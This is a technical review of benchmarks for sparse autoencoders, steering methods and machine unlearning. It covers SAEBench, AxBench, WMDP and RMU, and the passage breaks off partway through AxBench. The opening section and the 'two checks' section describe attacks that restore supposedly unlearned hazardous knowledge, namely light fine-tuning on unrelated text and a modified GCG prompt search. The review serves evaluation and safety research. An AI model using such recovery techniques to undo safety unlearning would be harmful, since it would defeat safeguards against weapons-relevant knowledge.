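# Benchmarks for Routine Stress Testing of Interpretability and Unlearning Methods

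## Why interpretability and unlearning claims needed routine tests

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network, and machine unlearning tries to remove something from one. Both fields work mostly on large language models. Their central claims are about things nobody can see directly, such as whether a unit inside the network stands for a particular concept or whether a piece of knowledge is gone, so researchers depend on scores. Since 2024, several groups have published shared test suites that anyone can run on a new method in the same way. SAEBench covers one family of interpretability tools, AxBench compares methods that alter a model from the inside with plain prompting and fine-tuning, and a number of unlearning evaluations check whether removed knowledge comes back.

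A case from 2024 shows why that last check is needed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, along with RMU, a method for removing such knowledge from a model. Later that year Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. The original model answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly and the unlearned one 29.9%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model (trained it a little further) on ten text examples unrelated to the hazardous material. Accuracy rose to 61.6%, recovering about nine tenths of the loss, while the model's score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell by less than two points. Ten unrelated passages cannot have taught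 the model the answers to some four hundred questions, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights, the numbers that training sets.

Li and colleagues had disclosed this weakness. They called RMU robust because two kinds of recovery attempt had failed, but an appendix to the same paper shows that fine-tuning on computer-security text brought the security score back. They had also designed RMU for companies that keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Recovery is not always so complete. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models stayed well below the original after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, so how much a model recovers depends heavily on the details. Still, 29.9% was a badly misleading measure of the knowledge left in that copy of Zephyr.

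### The tools and their vocabulary

A language model takes in text as tokens, each about the length of a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These lists, called activations, change with each input, whereas the model's weights are fixed after training. Much interpretability work looks for meaning in the activations, which is difficult because a single number seldom corresponds to a single concept.

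A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out the basic form. An encoder takes the activation $x$ and produces a longer list $h$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

Here $W_E$ and $b_E$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from $h$:

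$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second term penalizes active entries by adding up the sizes of the entries in $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active but makes the copy less accurate. In the main set of SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained, $h$ has between about 4,000 and 65,000 entries, of which roughly 20 to 1,000 are active at a time. The loss doesn't measure whether a person can understand the SAE; researchers hope that sparsity will make it understandable.

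Each entry of $h$ is a latent. The word "feature" is best kept for the property in the model that a latent ought to capture, because a latent may not match that property exactly. For example, an SAE might contain a latent that looks like a detector for words starting with S but, for no visible reason, activates on only 95% of them. Starting with S is the feature, and the latent is a flawed detector of it.

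A probe is much simpler than an SAE. It is a classifier, usually a linear one, trained on activations to predict whether a concept is present. For example, a researcher can label a few hundred film reviews as positive or negative and fit the classifier to the model's activations on them. If it then sorts new reviews correctly, the activations carry information about sentiment. The main attraction of an SAE is that, unlike a probe, it doesn't need labels. This difference also makes a probe an obvious alternative when a researcher uses an SAE to find a concept they can already name.

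Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. With an SAE, for instance, one can copy latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", decode the result and put it back into the model. If the edit works cleanly, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language people speak there. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the intervention stops.

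Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace the idea to privacy regulation, where a person asks a company to delete their data after the company has already trained a model on it. Retraining from scratch without the data would remove its influence, but this is prohibitively expensive for a large model. Practitioners instead approximate the result, typically by fine-tuning with two sets of text. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which performance should not change. In biology, the forget set might hold papers on making viruses more transmissible, and the retain set papers on general biology.

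What it would take for a fact to be really gone is a stricter question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, answer it with a harmless example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year were 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, and the condition is

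$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A person who held the unlearned weights, and could do anything at all with them, would be reduced to guessing between 1948 and 1949. (The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.) No experimenter can compute this quantity for a real language model, so everyone falls back on something measurable, and the most convenient thing to measure is how many questions the model gets right.

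### The datasets of 2024

Three datasets from 2024 supplied many of those questions. TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A commonly used subset has 200 question-answer pairs about ten of them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used this subset to study whether harmless text can bring unlearned knowledge back. Because these authors appear nowhere else, an experimenter knows exactly where the model's information about them came from. However, the model must first be fine-tuned on these facts, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning may look more robust on facts learned that way than on facts from the main training run, which is where the dangerous facts come from.

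WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the dataset from the opening case. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing the dangerous knowledge itself, Li and colleagues had experts write questions on material that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. WMDP is therefore a proxy metric by design, meaning a measurable score that stands in for a quality nobody can observe directly. MUSE, the remaining dataset, uses news articles and books to test verbatim memorisation, privacy leakage and how useful the model remains after unlearning.

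These datasets pose different tasks. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) separates "untraining", which removes the influence of specific documents, from unlearning, which removes a whole concept or capability. It classes WMDP as unlearning and places TOFU and the news part of MUSE close to untraining. The books part of MUSE falls in between, because all its passages belong to one fictional universe. A good result on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge of bioweapons.

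Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a few layers so that the activations on hazardous text move towards a fixed random vector with a large norm, which later layers process poorly. A second term in the loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original model's.

On Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues reported that accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while average MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. They pointed out that this average hid some damage, since accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance. They had used Wikipedia articles as their harmless text, and these gave the procedure no information about where dangerous virology ends and introductory virology begins.

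Newer work still builds on these early methods and benchmarks. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tries to improve on RMU, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports WMDP and MUSE scores. But a low score on a 2024 dataset is no longer strong evidence of unlearning by itself.

### Two checks that early papers often left out

One needed test was a comparison with a simple baseline, an established method run on the same task. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most work on improving SAEs compared new designs only with earlier SAEs, reporting how well each reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Those results don't show whether an SAE is worth using for a task such as detecting sentiment in a model's activations, when a plain probe might be enough. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the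 tasks in their suite.

Unlearning had a similar gap. Li and colleagues compared RMU with three other unlearning methods and found that it performed much better. Łucki and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard safety technique from outside the field that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used it to teach the model to refuse. DPO brought the biology score down to 27.9%, slightly below RMU's 29.9%. After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples, the score rose to 57.0% for DPO and 61.6% for RMU. On these scores, DPO worked at least as well as RMU, even though RMU was designed for unlearning.

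RMU still has advantages over refusal training. The DPO model had much lower general ability, scoring 49.7% on MMLU against 57.1% for RMU, and the answers were much easier to read off the DPO model's intermediate layers. These advantages are narrower than "removes hazardous knowledge", and the comparison was needed to identify them.

The other check was a serious attempt at recovery, and Li and colleagues did make some attempt. They trained linear probes on half of the biology and security questions, tested them on the other half, and got little better than chance. They also ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a prompt. GCG succeeded in under 50 steps against the original version of another model, Yi-34B, but had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps against the RMU version. They ran this attack on two prompts,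 one from biology and one from security.

Li and colleagues concluded from the probes that RMU does more than superficially mask the information, but they also wrote that a method that edits only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The second reading has held up better. A failed attack is weak evidence of unlearning because it covers only that attack, and Łucki and colleagues later recovered a substantial amount of the knowledge with a modified GCG.

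Successful recovery can also mislead. If an experimenter fine-tunes on the forget set and the score comes back, the model may have learned the material again, which no unlearning method could rule out. The ten unrelated examples in the opening case are stronger evidence than the appendix experiment in the original paper because they could reveal knowledge still in the model but contained almost nothing it could relearn.

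### What a shared suite can supply

Authors skip these checks because someone who has spent months on a method is badly placed to attack it, and a successful attack may make the paper unpublishable. Reviewers can ask for a comparison, but they come in late and rarely run anything themselves. Even willing authors had no agreed test to run, so two papers could both report success without using the same measure. Łucki and colleagues complained in 2024 that each unlearning benchmark had its own criterion: one used how unlikely a text was under the model, another multiple-choice accuracy, and another word overlap with a reference answer.

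A benchmark suite mainly reduces the work of testing. Karvonen and colleagues required that a single script run every test in SAEBench and that the whole set finish within one to two hours per SAE. They also trained and scored over 200 SAEs of seven designs, so researchers with a new SAE already have others to compare it with. When a test takes so little effort, leaving it out begins to look deliberate, and a reviewer can ask for the missing result without asking for a new research project.

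Test suites make sense as a minimum, but they are fixed and public, while the attacks that most weakened claims about RMU were tailored to it. Łucki and colleagues stress that an evaluator has to adapt the attack to the method. Researchers can also tune a method against any test they know is coming. A standard relearning test would have caught the failure in the opening case with little effort, but passing one is much weaker evidence than surviving attacks from a determined person who has read the paper and wants to break the method.

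### Reliability and construct validity

The suites are measuring instruments, and they can lack reliability or construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement on the same object gives the same score. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality its makers claim it measures. Designers can build in much of the reliability, as Karvonen and colleagues did by requiring every metric in SAEBench to be deterministic, but they can't ensure construct validity through such a requirement.

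Karvonen and colleagues mention an imaginary sparse autoencoder (SAE) with unlimited latents, exactly one of which is active at a time. It could assign every activation its own latent, with the activation itself as the direction. Reconstruction would be perfect, sparsity would be as good as possible, and repeated measurements would give the same scores. But the SAE would be a lookup table, and a person who studied it would learn nothing about how the model represents anything.

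*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting Zephyr-7B's activations as it ran lowered its accuracy on the WMDP security questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, with hardly any change on MMLU. This steering changed no weights, so whatever the model had stored was still there. The 26.47% is a good record of how the steered model answers, but it is no evidence that any knowledge was removed.

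Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary model but much weaker for one that has been altered to lower its score, because the low score may then have causes other than ignorance. When Deeb and Roger list what each kind of unlearning test measures, they describe direct questioning more narrowly, as a measure of how often a model reveals the information in regular use.

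Scores can also vary between papers, even on a multiple-choice exam. For Zephyr-7B before any unlearning, Li and colleagues reported 63.7% on the biology questions and Łucki and colleagues reported 64.4%, a difference of about nine questions out of 1,273. This difference hardly matters when a score falls by more than thirty points, but it could easily reverse the order of two methods that finish half a point apart.

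## SAEBench: eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because an SAE can improve on the usual plot of reconstruction quality against sparsity without becoming more useful. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had already described one way this can happen in *A is for Absorption*.

The main example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Latent 6510 activates on tokens that begin with S and looks like a detector for them, but it doesn't activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 activates on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT".

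Chanin and colleagues then traced the missing spelling information to latent 1085. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, zeroing it had no significant effect.

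They call this feature absorption, and it arises because SAEs are trained to be sparse. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for "short" and for starting with S would need both to be active on that token. If the "short" latent also includes the S direction, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction. They reproduced the effect with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was present. On the usual chart this counts as an improvement, because the SAE needs fewer active latents for the same reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

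### Five requirements and a time budget

Karvonen and colleagues required the suite to be fast (one to two hours per SAE), automated and reproducible. They also required it to cover a broad range of SAE behaviour (diversity) and to make new tests easy to add (extensibility).

On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, SAEBench took 110 minutes to evaluate one SAE with about 16,000 latents, after 152 minutes of preparation that later SAEs can reuse.

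| Measure | What the test does | Minutes per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Swaps activations for the SAE's copy and checks next-token prediction | 9 |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe latents and predict when they activate | 9 |
| k-sparse probing | Trains a probe on a handful of latents | 3 |
| Feature absorption | Looks for gaps in latents that detect first letters | 26 |
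| RAVEL | Changes one fact about a city or person and checks the others | 45 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deletes the latents behind an unwanted cue in a biased classifier | 6 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deletes the latents for one class and checks the probes for all classes | 2 |
| Unlearning | Pushes biology latents to negative values and repeats an exam | 10 |

The current documentation, SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, lists a second version of sparse probing and a total time of 115 minutes. For reproducibility, it recommends using the same batch size (how many inputs the computer processes at once) for every SAE being compared, because some steps can give slightly different results when the batch size changes.

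### Prediction and readability

Loss recovered is the traditional measure of reconstruction, and it checks how well the model still works when it has to run on the SAE's copy of its activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each $H$ is a cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's copy replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace them. If the untouched model has a loss of 3, the SAE's copy gives 3.35 and zeros give 10, the score is $(3.35 - 10)/(3 - 10) = 0.95$.

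A score of 0.95 looks close to perfect partly because a score of 0 represents a severely damaged model. An SAE that increased the loss by twice as much, to 3.70, would still score 0.90. Small differences near the top of this scale can therefore correspond to large differences in how much an SAE disturbs the model.

Automated interpretability estimates whether a person could understand the latents, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as a stand-in for a human judge. The test samples 1,000 latents. For each one, the model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short description. It then uses that description to predict which of 14 shuffled passages activate the latent. Four of them do, and the other ten are random. The score reflects how often the predictions are correct.

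If a latent is rare, a judge that marked none of the 14 passages would be right on about ten of them, or 71%, so a score that looks high may not mean much by itself. Earlier researchers also struggled to find statistically significant differences between SAE designs with this kind of test. The test does separate SAEs from cruder alternatives. In SAEBench, Gemma Scope latents scored well above individual neurons and above the directions from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the main axes of variation in data.

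### Finding one concept

Sparse probing checks whether a few latents capture a labeled concept, such as whether a review is positive. The test averages each latent's activation over a text, then picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It trains a linear probe on those latents alone and reports accuracy on new texts. The 35 tasks cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in reviews, human languages, programming languages, and news topics.

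Karvonen and colleagues run the test with one, two and five latents but concentrate on one, because ideally each concept would have its own latent. Every SAE clearly beat a probe on the same number of raw activation entries, which scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. That probe is a weak baseline, since nobody with labels would limit a probe to one entry out of 2,304. A later study made the fairer comparison, with probes without that limit, on 113 datasets. Different SAEs also scored within a narrow range, so the test provides little evidence about which design is best.

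The absorption measure turns the "short" example into a number. It first trains an ordinary probe for each starting letter and treats the probe's direction as the true direction of that feature in the model. Next it finds the latent that best predicts the letter. Sometimes two latents share the work harmlessly, as when one covers capital L and another lowercase l, so the test accepts an extra latent if it clearly improves the prediction. These are the main latents. For every token that the probe classifies correctly, the test then compares their contribution along the probe's direction with that of other latents:

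$$\text{absorption} = \frac{C_{\text{other}}}{C_{\text{other}} + C_{\text{main}}}$$

If the main latents contribute 6 units of "starts with S" and other latents contribute 2, absorption on that token is 0.25. Absorption is zero if the main latents account for the full amount in the model's activation. The final score is the average over tokens, and the charts show one minus that average so that higher is better.

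Chanin and colleagues had also required proof that deleting the absorbing latent changes the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this condition because it fails in later layers, where the model has already copied the letter information to another position in the text. Their version works at every layer but lacks the causal evidence that made the case of latent 1085 convincing. At the default settings, it also counts any other latent that adds even slightly to the probe's direction as absorbing, so some of what it records may be small incidental overlaps.

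First letters are convenient because the correct answer is never in doubt. But the measure doesn't test whether an SAE that handles spelling well also handles concepts like "deception" or "bioweapons" well.

### Pulling concepts apart

RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one property of an entity without changing its others, for example making a model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed it to compare many interpretability methods, including SAEs.

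Two scores describe the outcome. The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the chosen attribute takes the new value. The Isolation score is the share on which the other attributes keep their old values. RAVEL's final score averages the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

If the country changes on 80% of prompts and the other attributes survive on 60%, the result is 0.70.

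On the model Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues' own SAE scored 48.6% on entities outside the training data. A baseline that copies the whole activation from one entity to the other scored 40.5%. The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), scored 60.1%. MDAS uses labelled examples to learn directions that change one attribute and leave the others unchanged, so it is trained on nearly the same task it is tested on.

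Country and language, the attributes in the Paris example, were one of the hardest pairs to separate for all five supervised methods in the study. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may not store such facts separately, in which case no tool could score 100%. The scoring is also awkward for facts that follow from one another. Continent is another attribute of cities, so a perfect edit would leave the model placing Paris in both Japan and Europe.

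In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They choose which latents to swap by training a mask, a set of on-off switches, on 7,000 labelled examples. Half the examples reward changing the target attribute, and half reward leaving the others alone. The score thus shows whether the SAE contains a suitable set of latents, which a researcher without those labels might never find.

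Steering a few latents can change a model's answer even when the concept is spread over many more. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a stricter test, so in SCR and TPP they set latents to zero instead. Zeroing a small group of latents removes a concept completely only if that group contains all of it.

SCR automates a procedure called SHIFT, in which a person removes an unwanted cue from a classifier by deleting latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* introduced the automated version. One of its tasks uses biographies of professors and nurses. The experimenter trains a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The test then finds the latents most closely tied to gender, sets them to zero and tries the classifier on a balanced set with all four combinations:

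$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the deletion, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 81% and 95%, the deletion closes 21 points of the 35-point gap, so the score is 0.6.

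TPP needs no such biased data. It takes a dataset with several classes, such as five professions, and trains one probe per class. The test deletes the latents most relevant to one class and measures how far the accuracy of each probe falls:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \text{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \text{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Here $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after deleting the latents for class $i$. (Karvonen and colleagues print both differences with the opposite sign, which would give good SAEs negative scores, but they treat higher scores as better.) If deleting a profession's latents lowers the accuracy of its own probe by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by 3, TPP is 0.17.

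The main results for both SCR and TPP use a deletion of 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. TPP scores were best with more than 400 active latents per token, but SCR scores showed no such pattern, so the two tests may not measure the same quality. A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using either.

### Unlearning without a recovery test

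The remaining measure comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024). They found that changing SAE latents related to biology could suppress the answers to some WMDP biology questions. Setting the latents to zero did not work, so they had to set them to negative values, which SAE latents never normally take. When they used many latents to cover several topics, the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU.

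SAEBench applies the same idea automatically. It discards latents that activate too often on Wikipedia text (the retain set), then selects the 10 or 20 remaining latents that activate most often on the biology corpus (the forget set). Whenever one of these latents activates, the test replaces its value with a large negative one. The model then answers WMDP biology questions and MMLU questions on unrelated subjects: US history, geography, computer science and human aging. The test counts only questions that the original model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, which removes lucky guesses.

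The test tries 16 combinations of settings, keeps those at which accuracy on the MMLU questions stays above 99%, and takes the lowest biology accuracy among them. Because this selects the settings by their results on the biology questions, it gives a best case for each SAE. Someone who had to choose the settings in advance would probably do worse.

The procedure doesn't test whether the missing answers can be recovered by fine-tuning the altered model, training a probe or searching for a prompt. A relearning test would be an odd fit anyway, because the intervention is a form of steering and leaves the weights unchanged. The name "unlearning" overstates what the measure can show, which is whether an SAE has latents that suppress biology answers without disturbing history answers. That is a reasonable thing to want from an SAE, and Karvonen and colleagues group the measure with those for disentanglement.

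The measure is also narrow, because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets for a drop in accuracy to be meaningful. Scores depend on the SAE's position in the network too. Gemma Scope SAEs from the last layers that Karvonen and colleagues tried scored near zero, regardless of size.

### What the suite found about Matryoshka SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues' collection of over 200 SAEs covers seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka BatchTopK. ReLU is the basic form. The next five mostly change how the SAE keeps the number of active latents low. TopK, for instance, keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each design came in three widths, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

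The SAEs were trained on activations from the middle of two models, layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. For each width, the targets were 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 active latents per token, though the designs that control sparsity only through a penalty missed these somewhat. All SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so training data cannot explain differences in score.

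Matryoshka SAEs take their name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them with a loss that adds up several reconstruction errors (leaving aside a standard auxiliary term):

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. The main experiment used $m$ values of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, so the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct every activation as well as they can without the rest.

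This removes most of the incentive for absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is one of the first 2,048 latents and "short" is a later one. If the S latent stopped activating on "short", the smallest dictionary would have to reconstruct that token without information about its first letter, and its error would rise. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent covered female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general female-words latent no longer activated on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both latents, and the general one still activated on "Lily".

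SAEBench's tests compared the new Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, at an average of 40 active latents per token. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and BatchTopK explained 72%, so the Matryoshka SAE looks slightly worse on the usual chart. But its absorption rate was much lower, at 0.05 against 0.49. It needed one latent on average to represent a first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. It took about 50% longer to train.

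Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole collection. Below 100 active latents, Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction. Between 40 and 200 active latents, it had the best scores on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. It led the other designs by 30–40% on SCR and absorption.

As SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for the six standard designs, but only slightly worse for Matryoshka. SCR generally rose for Matryoshka and fell for most of the other designs. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen the widest standard SAE, which had the most severe absorption.

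Matryoshka often lost its lead above 200 active latents. Its advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model representing the tested concepts less well. Its lead on sparse probing was so narrow that they describe it as only "near best" there on their project page. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the result is not an independent confirmation. The nested loss directly targets absorption, so a large improvement on the absorption measure is expected if the method works as intended.

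That improvement is still the best-supported part of the finding, because the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is far too large for small flaws in the measure to explain, and the reason for it is clear. The broader claim that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better depends more on RAVEL once SCR and TPP are in doubt. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss still does not ensure that two training runs arrive at the same useful latents. SAEBench would not reveal this problem, because each of its measures scores one SAE at a time.

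A badly trained SAE can distort such comparisons. In the first release of the suite, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs, and Karvonen and colleagues warned that the field had made absorption much worse by adopting TopK and JumpReLU. They then improved their training method for ReLU SAEs, and in the March 2025 release ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. They believe the original ReLU SAEs had scored well because so many of their latents were dead, meaning that they never activated.

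### Ranking SAEs against each other

SAEBench is mainly a tool for comparing one SAE with another. Many scores rise or fall with sparsity, so a new design could appear better merely because it was less sparse. To avoid this, SAEBench recommends training several SAEs of the new design, with between 20 and 200 active latents, along with matching SAEs of an older design. In the discussion under the first announcement, Karvonen estimated that six SAEs with 16,000 latents cost about a dollar to train on Gemma-2-2B.

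SAEBench has no overall score, since any combined number would depend on arbitrary weights. As a rule of thumb, 50 to 150 active latents per token is a fair compromise between the measures for a general-purpose SAE.

SAEBench is less useful for deciding whether to use an SAE at all. Karvonen and colleagues put the details of where baselines beat SAEs in an appendix. The clearest figure in that appendix is the 0.87 that a supervised combination of MDAS and a trained mask scored on RAVEL. They call this a "skyline", a level to aim for, but someone who only wanted to edit one fact and leave the others alone would see it as the better method.

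Several other measures treat a supervised probe as the standard of correctness. Absorption counts only the tokens that the probe gets right, and SCR sets the top of its scale at the accuracy of a probe trained on the desired concept. An SAE is therefore very unlikely to outscore a plain probe on these measures. Chanin and colleagues had found that no Gemma Scope SAE matched the probe at recognising first letters.

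Karvonen and colleagues keep these tasks to cover many aspects of SAE quality and because some of them are diagnostic, meaning they are useful for what they reveal about an SAE. This is a fair defence, since an SAE that can't isolate a labelled concept such as sentiment is unlikely to be trustworthy on an unlabelled one. But a good score on sentiment shows only that an SAE can recover something a probe would have found anyway, not that it can be trusted on unlabelled concepts. Of the eight measures, only loss recovered and automated interpretability go beyond labelled concepts.

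## AxBench: steering methods against prompting and fine-tuning

SAEBench helps a researcher choose between SAEs, but someone who wants to steer a model could instead ask for the behaviour in a prompt or fine-tune the model on examples of it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these alternatives with a range of steering methods on the same test. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894, a common form of fine-tuning called LoRA averaged 0.615, and SAEs averaged 0.165.

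Two groups have since reported much higher scores for SAEs, but both also changed other parts of the test. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a steering test should compare.

### From an SAE label to a dataset

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with short descriptions of SAE latents. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, wrote these descriptions. The latents come from Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The benchmark uses Google's instruction-tuned versions of both models. AxBench tests detection and steering separately on 500 concepts at each of the four layers, for a total of eight tasks.

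Some of the concepts are easy to picture in a text, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", while others are very vague, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

Each concept has 144 training examples, each an instruction followed by a response. Half are positive examples, for which GPT-4o mini had to include the concept in its response, even if the result was not fully coherent. The other half are negative examples, which lack the concept and use Gemma's ordinary responses to randomly chosen instructions. Generating the examples cost less than one cent per concept.

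The evaluation set for detection has about 72 examples per concept, including hard negatives. GPT-4o mini creates these by listing words related to the concept, finding one with a second, unrelated meaning, and writing a response that uses the word in that other sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a hard negative might be a passage about the card game bridge, which a detector that responds only to the word "bridge" would misclassify.

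GPT-4o mini wrote all the positive examples in the training data and Gemma wrote all the negative ones, so a supervised method could partly learn to distinguish the two models' text. This shortcut fails on the hard negatives, which GPT-4o mini also wrote, but it works on the ordinary negatives. Wu and colleagues also tried a classifier that uses only word counts and no information from inside Gemma. It came close to the best methods on detection, and they say it exploits statistical biases in generated text.

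### Two ways to find a direction

Most of the steering methods in AxBench use one direction $w$ per concept, a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. Difference-in-means (DiffMean) finds it by subtracting one average from another:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

$H^+$ contains the activations on the positive examples and $H^-$ those on the negative examples. DiffMean requires no training. It scales $w$ to length one and detects the concept by taking the dot product $h \cdot w$, which is large when the activation $h$ points along $w$. It steers by replacing each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

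ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) learns its direction instead. Wu and colleagues introduced it in the same paper, so they had their own method in the comparison. For each token $i$ it computes a detection score

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

and averages the $k$ highest scores in the text. During training, it adds that amount of $w$ to every token's activation:

$$h_i \;\rightarrow\; h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{Top}\text{-}k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

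Training adjusts $w$ to make the altered model more likely to write the positive responses. A penalty on the scores outside the top $k$ keeps the detector quiet on most tokens:

$$\min_w \; -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \mathrm{Top}\text{-}k} |a_i|$$

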